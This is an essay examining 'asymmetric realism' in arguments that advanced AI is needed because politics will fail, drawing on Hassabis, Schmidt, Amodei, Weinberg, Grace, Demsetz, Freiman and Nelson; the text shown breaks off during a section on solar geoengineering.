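# Asymmetric realism: judging AI solutions and political alternatives by the same assumptions

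## The argument that AI is needed because politics will fail

Asymmetric realism is the mistake of assuming that a favoured option will go well while judging its alternative realistically, without giving a reason for the difference. Some critics of the artificial intelligence industry see this mistake in a common defence of building advanced AI, a technology that many of its own developers call dangerous. Defenders argue that AI can deal with threats such as pandemics, climate change and war, and that politics will not do so in time. The critics answer that this argument assumes AI will succeed and governments will fail, even though governments and their citizens would still have to pay for AI's inventions and put them to use.

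The defence is a *necessity argument*. It claims that the risks of advanced AI are justified because no less risky option would deal with some other grave danger. It compares two kinds of remedy. A *technical route* reduces a danger through something that AI invents or operates, such as a vaccine, a sensor or a cheap source of energy. A *political alternative* reduces the same danger through laws, treaties, public spending or changed behaviour, without taking the AI risk. A working invention has its effect only through *adoption*, which covers approval, funding, manufacture, distribution, acceptance and use. For example, a newly designed vaccine protects nobody until a regulator approves it, a factory makes it and people agree to take it. Much of the dispute is about how easily adoption happens.

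### Hassabis and Schmidt on climate

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, a TIME magazine interview (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis described the best case if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He hoped for cures for perhaps all diseases and for new energy sources, in about ten years or more. He saw no way to deal with climate change except more technology, saying, "I don't think we're going to get collective action together quick enough". He added that he would be very worried about society if he did not know that something as transformative as AI, which he compared to the cavalry, was on its way.

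Later in the interview, Hassabis explained how AI might help. If it helps to solve fusion, batteries and superconductors, energy would cost next to nothing, and clean water would follow, because a desalination plant needs only seawater and energy. People would then have less to fight over, since Hassabis sees scarcity of resources as a major source of both conflict and inequality. On this account, cheap energy would displace fossil fuels without anyone having to agree to use less, and it would reduce the disputes that politics has to settle. The second claim is much bolder, and Perrigo challenged it, pointing out that land would still be finite and that somebody would still own the new wealth. Hassabis granted that people's appetite for power would have to be "addressed politically", and that a world of abundance would probably need a new political philosophy.

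In the same interview, Hassabis called for international standards for how AI systems are built, what goals they are given and how people deploy them. When asked what keeps him up at night, he named these standards and cooperation between countries, companies and researchers, with AGI perhaps five to ten years away. So he expects countries to act together too slowly on climate, but wants them to act together on AI to a tighter deadline. He can consistently want this without predicting it, and he was plainly worried. But by his own account, AI will help us only if we build it correctly, and that requires the kind of agreement he had just given up on for climate.

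Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, had made a blunter version of the case the previous October, at a summit on AI and energy in Washington. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* reports that Schmidt funds the think tank that hosted it. The consultancy McKinsey expected data centres to draw 35 gigawatts by 2030, up from 17, according to Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024). Schmidt agreed that better batteries and power lines would help, but thought AI's growing electricity use would far outweigh the savings. Asked by the presenters whether this left room for conservation goals, he replied that the country would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI.

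Part of this reply fails even if every country will miss its climate target, because a country that misses by a little adds less warming than one that misses by a lot. The emissions from new data centres therefore still matter. The rest of the reply is a bet that AI will eventually prevent more emissions than it causes. In the reported remarks, Schmidt did not explain what solutions AI would produce, or who would install them in a country too disorganised to meet its targets.

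### The premises

Hassabis and Schmidt were speaking off the cuff, and neither laid out an argument step by step. A version that actually reaches the conclusion needs something like this:

1. Some danger other than AI will do grave harm unless something reduces it. (This concerns the danger itself.)
2. Laws, treaties, public spending and changed behaviour will not reduce it enough in time. (Politics.)
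3. Advanced AI will invent or operate something that could reduce it enough. (Technology.)
4. Governments, firms and the public will approve, fund, make, distribute, accept and use that thing in time. (Politics.)
5. No safer technology, such as ordinary research or a narrow AI system built for the one task, would do the same job. (Technology.)
6. The harm that AI development risks is smaller than the harm it would prevent. (Both: engineers have to keep control of the systems, and states and firms have to keep them out of the wrong hands.)

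It follows that running the risks of advanced AI is justified.

People state premises 2 and 3 but tend to omit premise 4. The omission matters because premises 2 and 4 are forecasts about much the same governments and publics. The AI researcher Katja Grace has criticized this mismatch as inconsistent.

One can accept premise 3 without accepting premise 2. Elsayed-Ali (2025) quotes a line by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about AI "fixing the climate" as an example of Silicon Valley's wild optimism. But Elsayed-Ali also thinks that AI could help countries meet critical climate targets, and wants policy to curb AI's own environmental harm. Someone with that view can welcome what AI invents without assuming that politics will fail, and so does not need the necessity argument.

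Soon after Schmidt's speech, Marcus criticised premise 5 in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, arguing that Schmidt had conflated very different kinds of AI. Marcus thought the large language models consuming all the power were unlikely to do much for the climate, while the specialised systems that might help were neither getting the money nor causing the damage. He also pointed to Schmidt's financial stake in AI companies, and complained that nearly every benefit claimed for AI was still a promise. That last complaint is much weaker now. By June 2026, AI models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies. The point about specialised systems is still strong, because it does not depend on general models being weak. If a narrow system can find a better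 battery, the need for that battery does not justify the risks of a general system. How often a narrow system is enough varies from problem to problem, so a defender of the necessity argument has to show that the danger in question requires a general one.

As for premise 6, Hassabis told Perrigo that researchers do not yet know enough to quantify the risk of AI systems escaping human control, though he considers it significant. It's hard to see how anyone could then be confident that the benefits outweigh it. His position is better read as a hope that the benefits will be worth the risk if researchers measure it and deal with it ahead of time.

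### The other version: nobody can stop it

People often give the same name to a different argument, that someone will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides, so careful developers should lead. Amodei made this argument most clearly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it much, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building it is so simple that if one company abstained, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce a halt or persuade them to give up something so valuable. He did think a slight slowdown was possible. Democracies could deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, and use the resulting lead to build more carefully. He complained that US policymakers had largely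 rejected even those proposals.

This argument does not use premise 3, so it would hold even if AI never cured a disease. It is also pessimistic about politics throughout, so it does not combine optimism about AI with doubt about government. Its weakness is that the people who forecast that developers will not stop include the heads of those developers, whose forecast partly describes their own plans. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop where there is money to be made and regulation changes where that is. Karpf also observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race whose pace Amodei wants to set.

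The forecast has also changed. In July 2026, researchers at the AI companies petitioned for a slower pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, saying that survival required coordination to slow the race. Axios also described the economic and geopolitical stakes weighing against a slowdown, including the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. In September, Amodei himself called for a slowdown. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that other major developers backed him and that policymakers gave a mixed response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published by November, Amodei (2026) still judged a stop or a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, and coordination with China on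 safety alongside the export controls.

Amodei can hold both positions without contradicting himself, because slowing AI development is different from stopping it. But in January the only way he described of dealing with authoritarian rivals was to deny them chips, and ten months later he was recommending talks with the largest of them. Anyone whose case for building AI depends on what politics can never do should probably allow more room for being wrong about that.

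People freely mix the two versions of the argument. Amodei's November essay gives both reasons in one sentence, that authoritarian states must not get AI first and that AI has great benefits. But either version can fail without the other. An enforceable treaty on AI would refute the claim that nobody can stop it, but would not affect the hope of cures. If ordinary politics proved able to handle climate change and pandemics, the race between countries would still continue. The accusation of asymmetric realism is aimed mainly at the hope of cures.

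### Weinberg's technological fix

The classic reasons for expecting more of technology than of politics are much older than the present AI industry. Weinberg (1966) set them out in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, a speech for an alumni award at the University of Chicago. Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the US government's big research centres, and had coined the term "technological fix" the year before, according to Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*.

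Weinberg argues that solving a social problem takes far more decisions than solving an engineering problem. A social problem exists because many people behave in ways that hurt society, and solving it requires persuading many of them to behave differently, such as by having fewer children, driving more carefully or giving up racial prejudice. By contrast, once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, organising the Manhattan Project was relatively simple. Weinberg therefore asks how many social problems could be turned into engineering problems. His technological fix either removes the problem without any change in people's attitudes, or alters it so that a solution becomes more feasible.

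Weinberg's best example is contraception. A woman on the pill has to stay motivated every day, and one lapse can undo months of effort, whereas she has to accept an intrauterine device only once. He also borrows the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's point that a safer car will cut road deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than a campaign to teach people to drive better. Weinberg even thought the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than the great religious teachers, because it frightened leaders and didn't require them to become better people.

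Contraception is a much fairer test than the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project comparison sets all the work of changing a society against only the first half of a technical solution, the invention. Adoption was barely an issue, because the customer was one government at war that had ordered the product. With contraception, Weinberg counts the users' decisions on both sides, and the device still requires only one where the social alternative requires hundreds. This is a good reason to judge a technical solution more favourably than its rival, but it applies only to particular devices and has to be established in each case by checking who must agree to what.

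Weinberg's long example, water, shows how a technical solution can run into obstacles before it reaches the people it is meant to help. He argued that persuading Californians to use less water is slow and uncertain, while taking water from the sea deprives no one else. He had little doubt that huge plants producing both power and fresh water would appear on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and he expected very large nuclear reactors eventually to make the water cheap enough for farming, at less than ten cents per thousand gallons. He also hoped desalination would promote peace, since Arab states would have less reason to wreck Israel's Jordan River project if Israel had a desalination plant in reserve. Almost sixty years later, Hassabis made nearly the same argument to TIME, linking cheap energy to desalinated seawater and less conflict. Weinberg's nuclear desalination plants had not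 spread along the world's coasts by the 1980s. Public resistance, cost and regulation all hindered nuclear power, and Weinberg, who thought the feasibility of such technology was relatively easy to assess, had not allowed for much of that.

But he conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable, and to replace one social problem with another, which is why the peace of the hydrogen bomb was fragile. The contraceptive device solves only part of the problem where a man's standing depends on how many children he has. Putting any fix into effect takes "a positive social action", he wrote, and technology "will never replace social engineering". Technology gives social engineers more options and, above all, more time. So the founding text of the technological fix already includes the need for adoption. It also supports a weaker conclusion than the necessity argument needs. If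 technology mainly gives politics more time, politics still has to use that time, and the defender of AI can't also assume that it never will.

### Protection against everything at once

A more abstract argument leaves out the particular devices. If people built a superintelligence, a system much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, and it reliably did what was good for them, it could protect humanity against all other catastrophes. On this view, every year without it leaves humanity needlessly exposed to those catastrophes.

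McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, quantifies this for existential risk, the chance of human extinction or something comparably final. McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to them, and step risks, which spike with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make that step safe, but state risks accumulate in the meantime.

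In 2022 McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. By these estimates, delay lowers the total risk as long as all other dangers together add less than about one point a year. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 per cent a year, which is ten thousand times too little to justify hurrying. Only man-made dangers could be large enough, and McAleese worries most about synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology.

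The rule of one point a year favours haste too much, because an outside catastrophe makes no difference if the AI would have ended everything anyway. If the step carries a risk *a*, one more year of research reduces that risk by *d*, and everything else carries a yearly risk *s*, then waiting a year multiplies humanity's chance of coming through by (1 − *s*)(1 − *a* + *d*)/(1 − *a*). This exceeds 1 whenever *s* is below *d*/(1 − *a* + *d*). With McAleese's figures, the break-even point is 0.01/0.51, or about 2 per cent a year, so other dangers would have to be twice as large as the simple rule suggests before speed became the safer choice.

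All of these inputs are guesses, as McAleese openly acknowledges. A more important assumption for the dispute over politics is not quantified. McAleese writes that an aligned superintelligence would, by definition, be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. It would devise protective technologies, and the model treats devising them as enough to provide protection, without considering whether they would be adopted.

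The calculation can easily include a discount for incomplete use of AI's protections. Suppose that governments, firms and publics use only half of the protection available. A year's delay then does half as much harm, and the other dangers must be twice as large to justify hurrying. The discount wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that imposed its protections without asking anyone, but few people who publicly make the necessity argument recommend that. Even without the discount, the calculation doesn't always support moving faster. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined, and recommends advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

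### Amodei on what limits intelligence

Amodei is probably the most careful optimist in this debate. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what the world might look like five to ten years after the arrival of AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and runs in millions of copies. It sketches what happens if everything goes right, and he does not present it as proof that the risks are worth taking. But it contains the best account of premises 3 and 4 that any leading developer has given.

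Amodei borrows his central question from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Amodei similarly asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. He names five limits. Events in the outside world, such as cell growth, happen at their own speed. Data may be lacking. Some systems are chaotic and can't be predicted far ahead, however much intelligence is applied. Physical laws set absolute bounds. The fifth limit is what he calls "constraints from humans", which include legal requirements on clinical trials, people's unwillingness to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. He gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as examples of inventions that work well but have done less than they could because of regulation or misplaced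 fear. He expects greater intelligence to make it possible, over time, to get around many of these limits, for instance by improving the clinical trial system, though some will never disappear completely.

He predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argues that much of the field's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often long after the discoveries first became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This suggests a shortage of insight, which AI could supply.

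Amodei then turns to adoption. Clinical trials are slow, he argues, largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect the benefit. Drugs with large effects go faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. Medicine also has an unusually good record of getting its products used. For the poorest countries, he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could arrive within five to ten years, given a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy. He likes remedies that need fewer people to cooperate, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, or the release of altered mosquitoes, which takes one or a few central decisions instead of a campaign to treat millions. Weinberg made the same argument about the contraceptive device, and it is sound here for the same reason.

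He is less confident in AI the more a task depends on people. He is less sure that AI can bring economic growth to poor countries than that it can invent things, because corruption and weak institutions limit growth and governments would have to choose to take its advice. He is more pessimistic about peace, and sees no strong reason to think that AI makes it more likely, since both sides in a conflict can use the same tools. He says outright that technology is not the only constraint on climate progress, but he hopes that better technology will make cutting emissions so much cheaper that many of the objections will weaken. He assumes that less will depend on politics, not that politics will go well, and one can check that assumption by asking what the objections were and how many were about cost.

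Amodei may still be too hopeful. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agreed with much of his essay but expected slower progress because it considered human imperfections and existing legal and institutional constraints more binding than he does. Amodei's later writing gives this view some support. In his June 2026 essay on policy, he explained why governments fail to keep up with AI by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Governments also run the clinical trial system and the aid budgets on which his medical forecast depends. His figure of one half for the poorest countries is also a guess, with no calculation behind it, and it assumes a good deal of political effort.

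In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei remarks in passing that individuals mostly end up adopting new technology despite their complaints, while the technologies that get stuck, like nuclear power, tend to be those that depend on a collective decision. This is the essay's most useful point for judging the necessity argument because, if he is right, we can't be equally confident that everything on Hassabis's list will be adopted. A household or a carmaker can decide on its own to buy a better battery, but a fusion plant needs a licence, a site, a grid connection and neighbours who will accept it, as did the reactors that Weinberg was counting on in 1966.

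## The charge of inconsistent assumptions

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, made one of the sharpest complaints that people expect more of engineering than of politics, before the remarks by Hassabis and Schmidt. She was criticizing researchers who thought AI might kill everyone but dismissed any attempt to slow it down.

The essay opens with a satirical dialogue. "Some people" warn that AI might kill everyone and propose to prevent this by designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness. Others say this sounds extremely ambitious, and the first group replies that it is very important and that they are extremely smart. Fifteen years later the first group gives up, and the others ask whether somebody should perhaps try to stop the dangerous AI from being built. The first group answers that this would involve coordinating many people, and that they may be arrogant enough to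 think they can build a machine that turns the world into a paradise, but they "aren't delusional".

Grace mainly objects to applying "such different standards of ambition" to technical solutions and to slowing AI down. Researchers meet enormous technical difficulties with enormous effort, but people drop the idea of slowing AI down at the first difficulty. Grace calls this a "can't do attitude" and compares it to that of a friend who, invited to the beach, mentions that a package is coming later and that it might be windy. If Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, had taken that attitude to the technical problem in 2005, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up. Grace guesses that some slowing would be good, and is more confident that people should at least think about it.

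The dialogue is a little unfair, since it gives the same speakers opinions that different people may have held, and Grace admits to seeing only a small part of the AI safety community. But the complaint still applies to anyone who holds both opinions.

### Technologies that people held back

Some researchers dismissed the idea of slowing AI because they thought nobody could hold back a valuable technology. Grace answers by listing technologies that she guesses are worth a lot of money but that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide, by Grace's figure. Very different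 countries have barely pursued the genetic manipulation of humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to abstain.

Progress sometimes stalls even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses.

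Grace uses these cases to argue that societies can restrain AI, but they are also evidence about adoption, and that evidence is awkward for optimists. People hope AI will design things like a strep A vaccine, but for thirty years the obstacle to one was a regulator. Penicillin is a more hopeful case, because it lacked someone to do the development work, and AI might well have done it.

The list is weaker evidence that politics can get large things built. Grace herself points out that obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work, so she thinks even ignorant regulation could slow AI. A government can ban a trial with one decision, whereas replacing a country's power stations takes thousands of decisions, most of which have to go right. So someone could accept every item on the list, conclude that slowing AI is feasible, and still be pessimistic about climate policy.

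### From making AI safe to using AI as a cure

Grace compares two ways of dealing with the danger from AI itself: trying to make it safe and slowing it down. The necessity argument is about other dangers, which AI is supposed to remedy. Among the objections to slowing down, Grace lists the claim that advanced AI would reduce other existential risks by more than it adds, but she doesn't answer it. In a note, she says she hadn't heard the claim recently and quotes Nick Beckstead making it in 2015, seven years before McAleese quantified the same reasoning. Grace returned to the subject in 2026.

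A critic who uses Grace's 2022 complaint against the necessity argument has to add that adopting a technical solution depends on the same governments and publics as the political alternative. Grace can say that designing a safe machine doesn't look any easier than persuading people not to build a dangerous one. But the two tasks call for different abilities, and a researcher could reply that the field happens to be better at mathematics than at diplomacy. That reply fails once the technical plan also depends on diplomacy. The complaint then concerns two forecasts that may contradict each other, rather than people's attitude to difficulty.

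### The same complaint in economics and philosophy

Economists have argued about such comparisons for decades. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) attacked what he called the nirvana approach, in which economists compare an existing, imperfect institution with an ideal one and conclude that the existing one is inefficient. He wanted them to compare real institutions with each other. His example was a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow, who argued that private enterprise would invest too little in invention, and that the government or some other body not run for profit should therefore finance research. Demsetz replied that nobody can tell whether the government would do better "solely by examining the free enterprise solution". The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches one contestant and then awards the prize to the other, unseen.

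Demsetz thought the nirvana approach led to several mistakes. One is to assume that an alternative is better without examining it. Another, which he called the fallacy of the free lunch, is to forget that moving to the alternative takes resources. He also warned against solutions that would work only if people were different. Arrow had worried that private firms avoid risk, but government employees avoid it too. Demsetz also thought politicians held back improvements to the postal service because they might lose votes by laying off postal workers.

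These mistakes are easy to find in loose talk about AI, and Schmidt's bet is an example of the first. But Demsetz's argument is narrower than people sometimes make it. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces the passage in which he allows an ideal as a yardstick, so long as the analyst measures every practical option against it. He also did not claim that markets are always better. Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) quotes his complaint that people who wanted to replace the market could not yet predict how the government bodies replacing it would behave.

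In 1969 the market's faults were well known and government was the untested option, whereas in the dispute over AI the well-known faults are those of politics. The rule applies to both sides of this dispute, so a critic who compares the existing AI industry with a treaty that nobody has negotiated is making Arrow's mistake.

Demsetz asks for a realistic account of each option but doesn't say how to keep the accounts comparable. In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) propose using the same model of human behaviour for every institution, a rule economists now call behavioural symmetry. Their reason is the same one scientists have for changing only one thing at a time in an experiment. If an economist assumes selfish people in markets and public-spirited people in politics, and politics comes out ahead, nobody can tell whether the institution or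 the assumption made the difference. Anyone who wants to assume different motives in different places therefore bears the burden of proof.

The rule allows for people behaving differently in different settings, provided the settings explain the difference. Brennan and Buchanan write that, for an economist, the relevant explanation is a difference in what each choice costs. A voter who rejects an expensive fuel tax and then buys a cheap electric car hasn't changed character. An AI optimist who predicts both is applying the rule correctly, and only needs to show that the car will be cheap.

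Behavioural symmetry doesn't require a low opinion of people. Tilley, Brennan and Munger (2025), in *Behavioral symmetry*, combine it with the assumption that everyone is mainly self-interested, but Thomas and Thomas (2024), in *Behavioral symmetry with humanomics*, combine it with people who act out of fellow feeling and want to deserve praise. Brennan and Buchanan say explicitly that symmetry does nothing to establish which model of human behaviour is right.

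It therefore helps to separate two tests of someone's assumptions about people and states. The assumptions pass the *consistency test* if they stay the same for every option, unless there is a reason for the difference. They pass the *accuracy test* if they match how people and states behave. A person who expects everyone to act like a saint, in parliaments and laboratories alike, passes the consistency test but fails the accuracy test.

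Brennan and Buchanan have a separate argument for making pessimistic assumptions when choosing between institutions. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the profit-maximising price and the other half charge the competitive price out of public spirit. With straight-line demand, the loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in output, so a monopolist charging the average of the two prices would do a quarter of the harm of a greedy one. The actual average harm is half that of a greedy monopolist, because the public-spirited half do none. Anyone who reasons from average behaviour will underestimate the harm by a factor of two.

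This applies to the people who would build and use AI as much as to politicians, and perhaps more, since one reckless developer could do far more harm than one careful developer could make up for. An optimist about AI could therefore quote it to defend pessimism about politicians, but not to defend planning for the worst in politics and the best in technology.

### Freiman's argument against Rawls

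The closest model for the charge against the necessity argument comes from political philosophy. *Unequivocal Justice* (Freiman 2017) criticises John Rawls, whose theory of justice is about which institutions would be right under *full compliance*, where everyone accepts the principles of justice and lives by them. Under *partial compliance*, some people don't do what they ought to.

Freiman's example is a town that needs a levee before a storm. If enough people stack sandbags, every house is safe, including those of people who didn't help. One person's sandbags won't determine whether the levee holds, so everyone is tempted to stay home, and the town floods. Rawls's solution to such problems is for the state to make people contribute, for instance through a tax. Freiman points out that good government has the same problem as the levee. One citizen's effort to keep the state honest and competent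 hardly changes anything, and everyone benefits from a good state whether or not they helped, so it is unclear why people who won't carry sandbags would make that effort.

So the assumption that makes the state necessary also gives us reason to doubt that it will do its job. The charge against the necessity argument has the same structure, with AI in place of the state.

Cohen, in a review of *Unequivocal Justice*, describes another of Freiman's devices, a "Twin Rawls" who shares Rawls's principles but assumes that people are just in the marketplace and viciously selfish in politics. Twin Rawls concludes that justice requires little or no state. Most readers would see that he had built the conclusion into his assumptions, and Freiman thinks they should be equally suspicious of Rawls's own argument. The same swap is a useful test of arguments for AI. If an argument would look silly with its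 optimism about AI and its pessimism about politics swapped, then its conclusion depends entirely on those forecasts, and someone needs to defend them.

People can sometimes defend making different assumptions about officials and other citizens. Cohen suggests that a follower of Rawls might do so by comparing officials to referees. Citizens can select referees carefully, punish corruption severely and bring up children to respect fair refereeing, until officials really do act on different reasons from everyone else. Cohen thinks Freiman would probably answer that the people who select the referees have the same failings as the people who need them. Cohen doesn't settle the question, saying that a lot will depend on empirical details.

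The details of particular cases could well favour the optimist about AI in some cases. A drug regulator has to decide on an application under rules that define what counts as evidence, while a diplomat at a climate conference can go home without an agreement. Someone who expects the regulator to approve a good vaccine and the conference to fail therefore has a reason for treating the two differently.

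### The charge, step by step

With the premise about adoption in place, the charge runs as follows:

1. A defender of AI judges that governments, firms and the public will not do some particular thing, X, in time. X might be paying for a costly programme, or accepting an unpopular measure.
2. The defender rejects the political alternative for that reason.
3. The technical route also works only if the same people do X, or something at least as hard.
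4. The defender gives no reason why they would do it for the technical route and not for the political alternative.
5. So if the pessimism is right, the technical route fails too. If the technical route would succeed, the pessimism was overstated, and the defender has lost the stated reason for rejecting the political alternative.

The third step contains two charges of different strength. If the technical route needs exactly X, the defender has contradicted himself. If it needs something else that is equally hard, he might still be right about both routes, because people sometimes do one hard thing and fail at another, but he hasn't given a reason to believe it.

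The charge of inconsistency can fail because the two options may need different amounts of cooperation. Let *p* be the least cooperation the political alternative needs (its *cooperation threshold*), *t* the threshold of the technical route, and *c* the amount of cooperation that people will really provide. The necessity argument requires *c* to be too small for politics but large enough for technology, so that *t* ≤ *c* < *p*. These assumptions are consistent as long as *t* is smaller than *p*, so the critic has to show that it isn't, or at least that the defender never checked. The notation simplifies by treating cooperation as a single quantity, although agreeing to an injection and letting foreign inspectors into a weapons plant are different kinds of cooperation.

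Most people would state these forecasts as probabilities, and the charge still applies when they do. Suppose a defender gives politics a 10 per cent chance of dealing with some danger, gives AI an 80 per cent chance of inventing a remedy, and assumes the remedy will be adopted. AI then looks eight times as promising. If adoption also has only a 10 per cent chance, AI's overall chance falls to 8 per cent, slightly lower than that of politics.

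The defender can fairly reply that two poor chances are better than one. If they are independent, having both raises the total chance of success from 10 to about 17 per cent. But they may not be independent, and if a remedy from AI would be used only where politics would have solved the problem anyway, it adds nothing. How much AI adds therefore depends on how often the two would fail for the same reason, and the defender still has to weigh that gain against the risk of building AI.

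The charge gives no reason to think that politics will succeed, and it has no bearing on whether AI can invent the remedy. Even if the last step is right, both options could fail, and politics could fail for some reason other than X. A critic who claims that AI will disappoint, or that a treaty would hold, needs ordinary evidence for that claim.

### Whether invention is simply easier than cooperation

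The obvious objection is that inventing things and cooperating are different skills, and that humanity has been much better at the first. In *Physical and Social Technologies, and Their Evolution*, the economist Richard Nelson argues that societies have more trouble improving their "social technologies", such as forms of business organisation, public policies and legal systems, than their physical ones. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), he writes that people have learned to prevent or cure many deadly diseases but have made little progress in how they educate children.

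Nelson's explanation is that progress depends on trying many things and keeping what works. That is easier when people can specify a technique exactly, copy it reliably, agree on what counts as better, and test it cheaply before using it at full scale. Hybrid corn, one of his examples, met these conditions well. Farmers could plant the seed and see whether it made more money. A management method such as the quality circle, in which small groups of workers meet to solve problems in their own work, is harder to specify exactly. A firm that tries to copy it may do something different and never find out whether it helped.

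This is a good reason to be more hopeful about what AI can invent than about what politics can arrange. It supports the necessity argument's premises that AI will find a remedy and that politics will not. The premise between them, about adoption, is harder to defend, because licensing a drug or running a vaccination campaign is itself a social technology in Nelson's sense. An optimist who relies on Nelson for the invention has to accept his pessimism about much of what comes afterwards.

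But some of the cooperation is easier to get for a physical invention, because its results can show that it works. Nelson says that hybrid corn spread because farmers correctly came to believe it was profitable, and that polio vaccines came into widespread use in the 1950s because doctors had good evidence that they were highly effective. The advantage is greatest where the person who adopts the invention also benefits from it, as the farmers did. It is much smaller for a device that costs its owner money and mainly protects strangers.

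Nelson's conditions also support Grace's original comparison. AI safety meets them much less well than hybrid corn did, because nobody can safely test at full scale whether a superintelligence will turn on its makers, and people don't agree on what a good enough result would look like. Grace's essay also quotes Yudkowsky's view that having to succeed on the first critical try would make the problem terrifically hard even with unlimited time. So a researcher can't easily justify the different standards of ambition by saying that making AI safe is a technical problem and that people are good at those.

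The record of cooperation is also a problematic forecast, because what people expect of each other affects what they do. Grace shows this with a small model of two rivals. A side loses one unit by building, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. In an ordinary arms race like this, each side should build regardless of what the other does. Grace then adds a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed if either side builds, in which case each side loses ten units. If the rival builds, building loses 6 units on average and holding back loses 10. If the rival holds back, building loses 1 on average and holding back loses nothing. So each side should do whatever it expects the other to do.

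With these payoffs, that holds for any chance of disaster between 45 and 90 per cent. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and the loss from extinction would surely be more than ten times the cost of building. If that loss were 1,000 units, a side whose rival held back should hold back too once the chance of disaster passed about 1 per cent.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, reaches the same conclusion and adds that expecting a race can help cause one, because a country that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race, which gives the rival a reason too. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation, thinks international agreement would be harder still, and notes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless. But he wants serious effort on both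 restraint and technical safety, and he examines what could go wrong with restraint without treating the difficulties as a reason to give up on it.

The model is less reassuring about climate change, where the incentives look more like those of Freiman's levee. A country that keeps burning coal still benefits when others cut their emissions, so expecting others to cooperate gives it no reason to join them. Either that incentive has to change, for instance through a treaty with penalties, or clean energy has to become cheap enough that countries choose it out of self-interest.

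## The same dispute over cooling the planet

Some scientists have proposed limiting warming through solar geoengineering, which means reflecting a little more sunlight back into space so that the planet stays cooler even as greenhouse gases build up. This needs neither a treaty with penalties nor cheap clean energy. The usual case for it starts from the failure of climate politics, so philosophers have had to ask whether the politics of cooling would go any better. They have debated this more thoroughly than anyone has yet debated the same question for AI.

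The most widely discussed method is to release sulphur in the stratosphere, where it forms tiny reflective particles. Volcanoes do this naturally. Mount Pinatubo put about ten million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere in 1991, and the Earth's surface was about 0.5°C cooler over the following year. *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006) used measurements from the eruption to estimate how much sulphur deliberate cooling would require. Sulphur pollution near the ground also cools the planet, but it contributes to more than 500,000 deaths a year. Replacing its cooling effect would take one or two million tonnes of sulphur a year in the stratosphere, at a cost of $25 to $50 billion. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take nearly three times as much. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans, and the particles could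 shift rainfall and damage the ozone layer.

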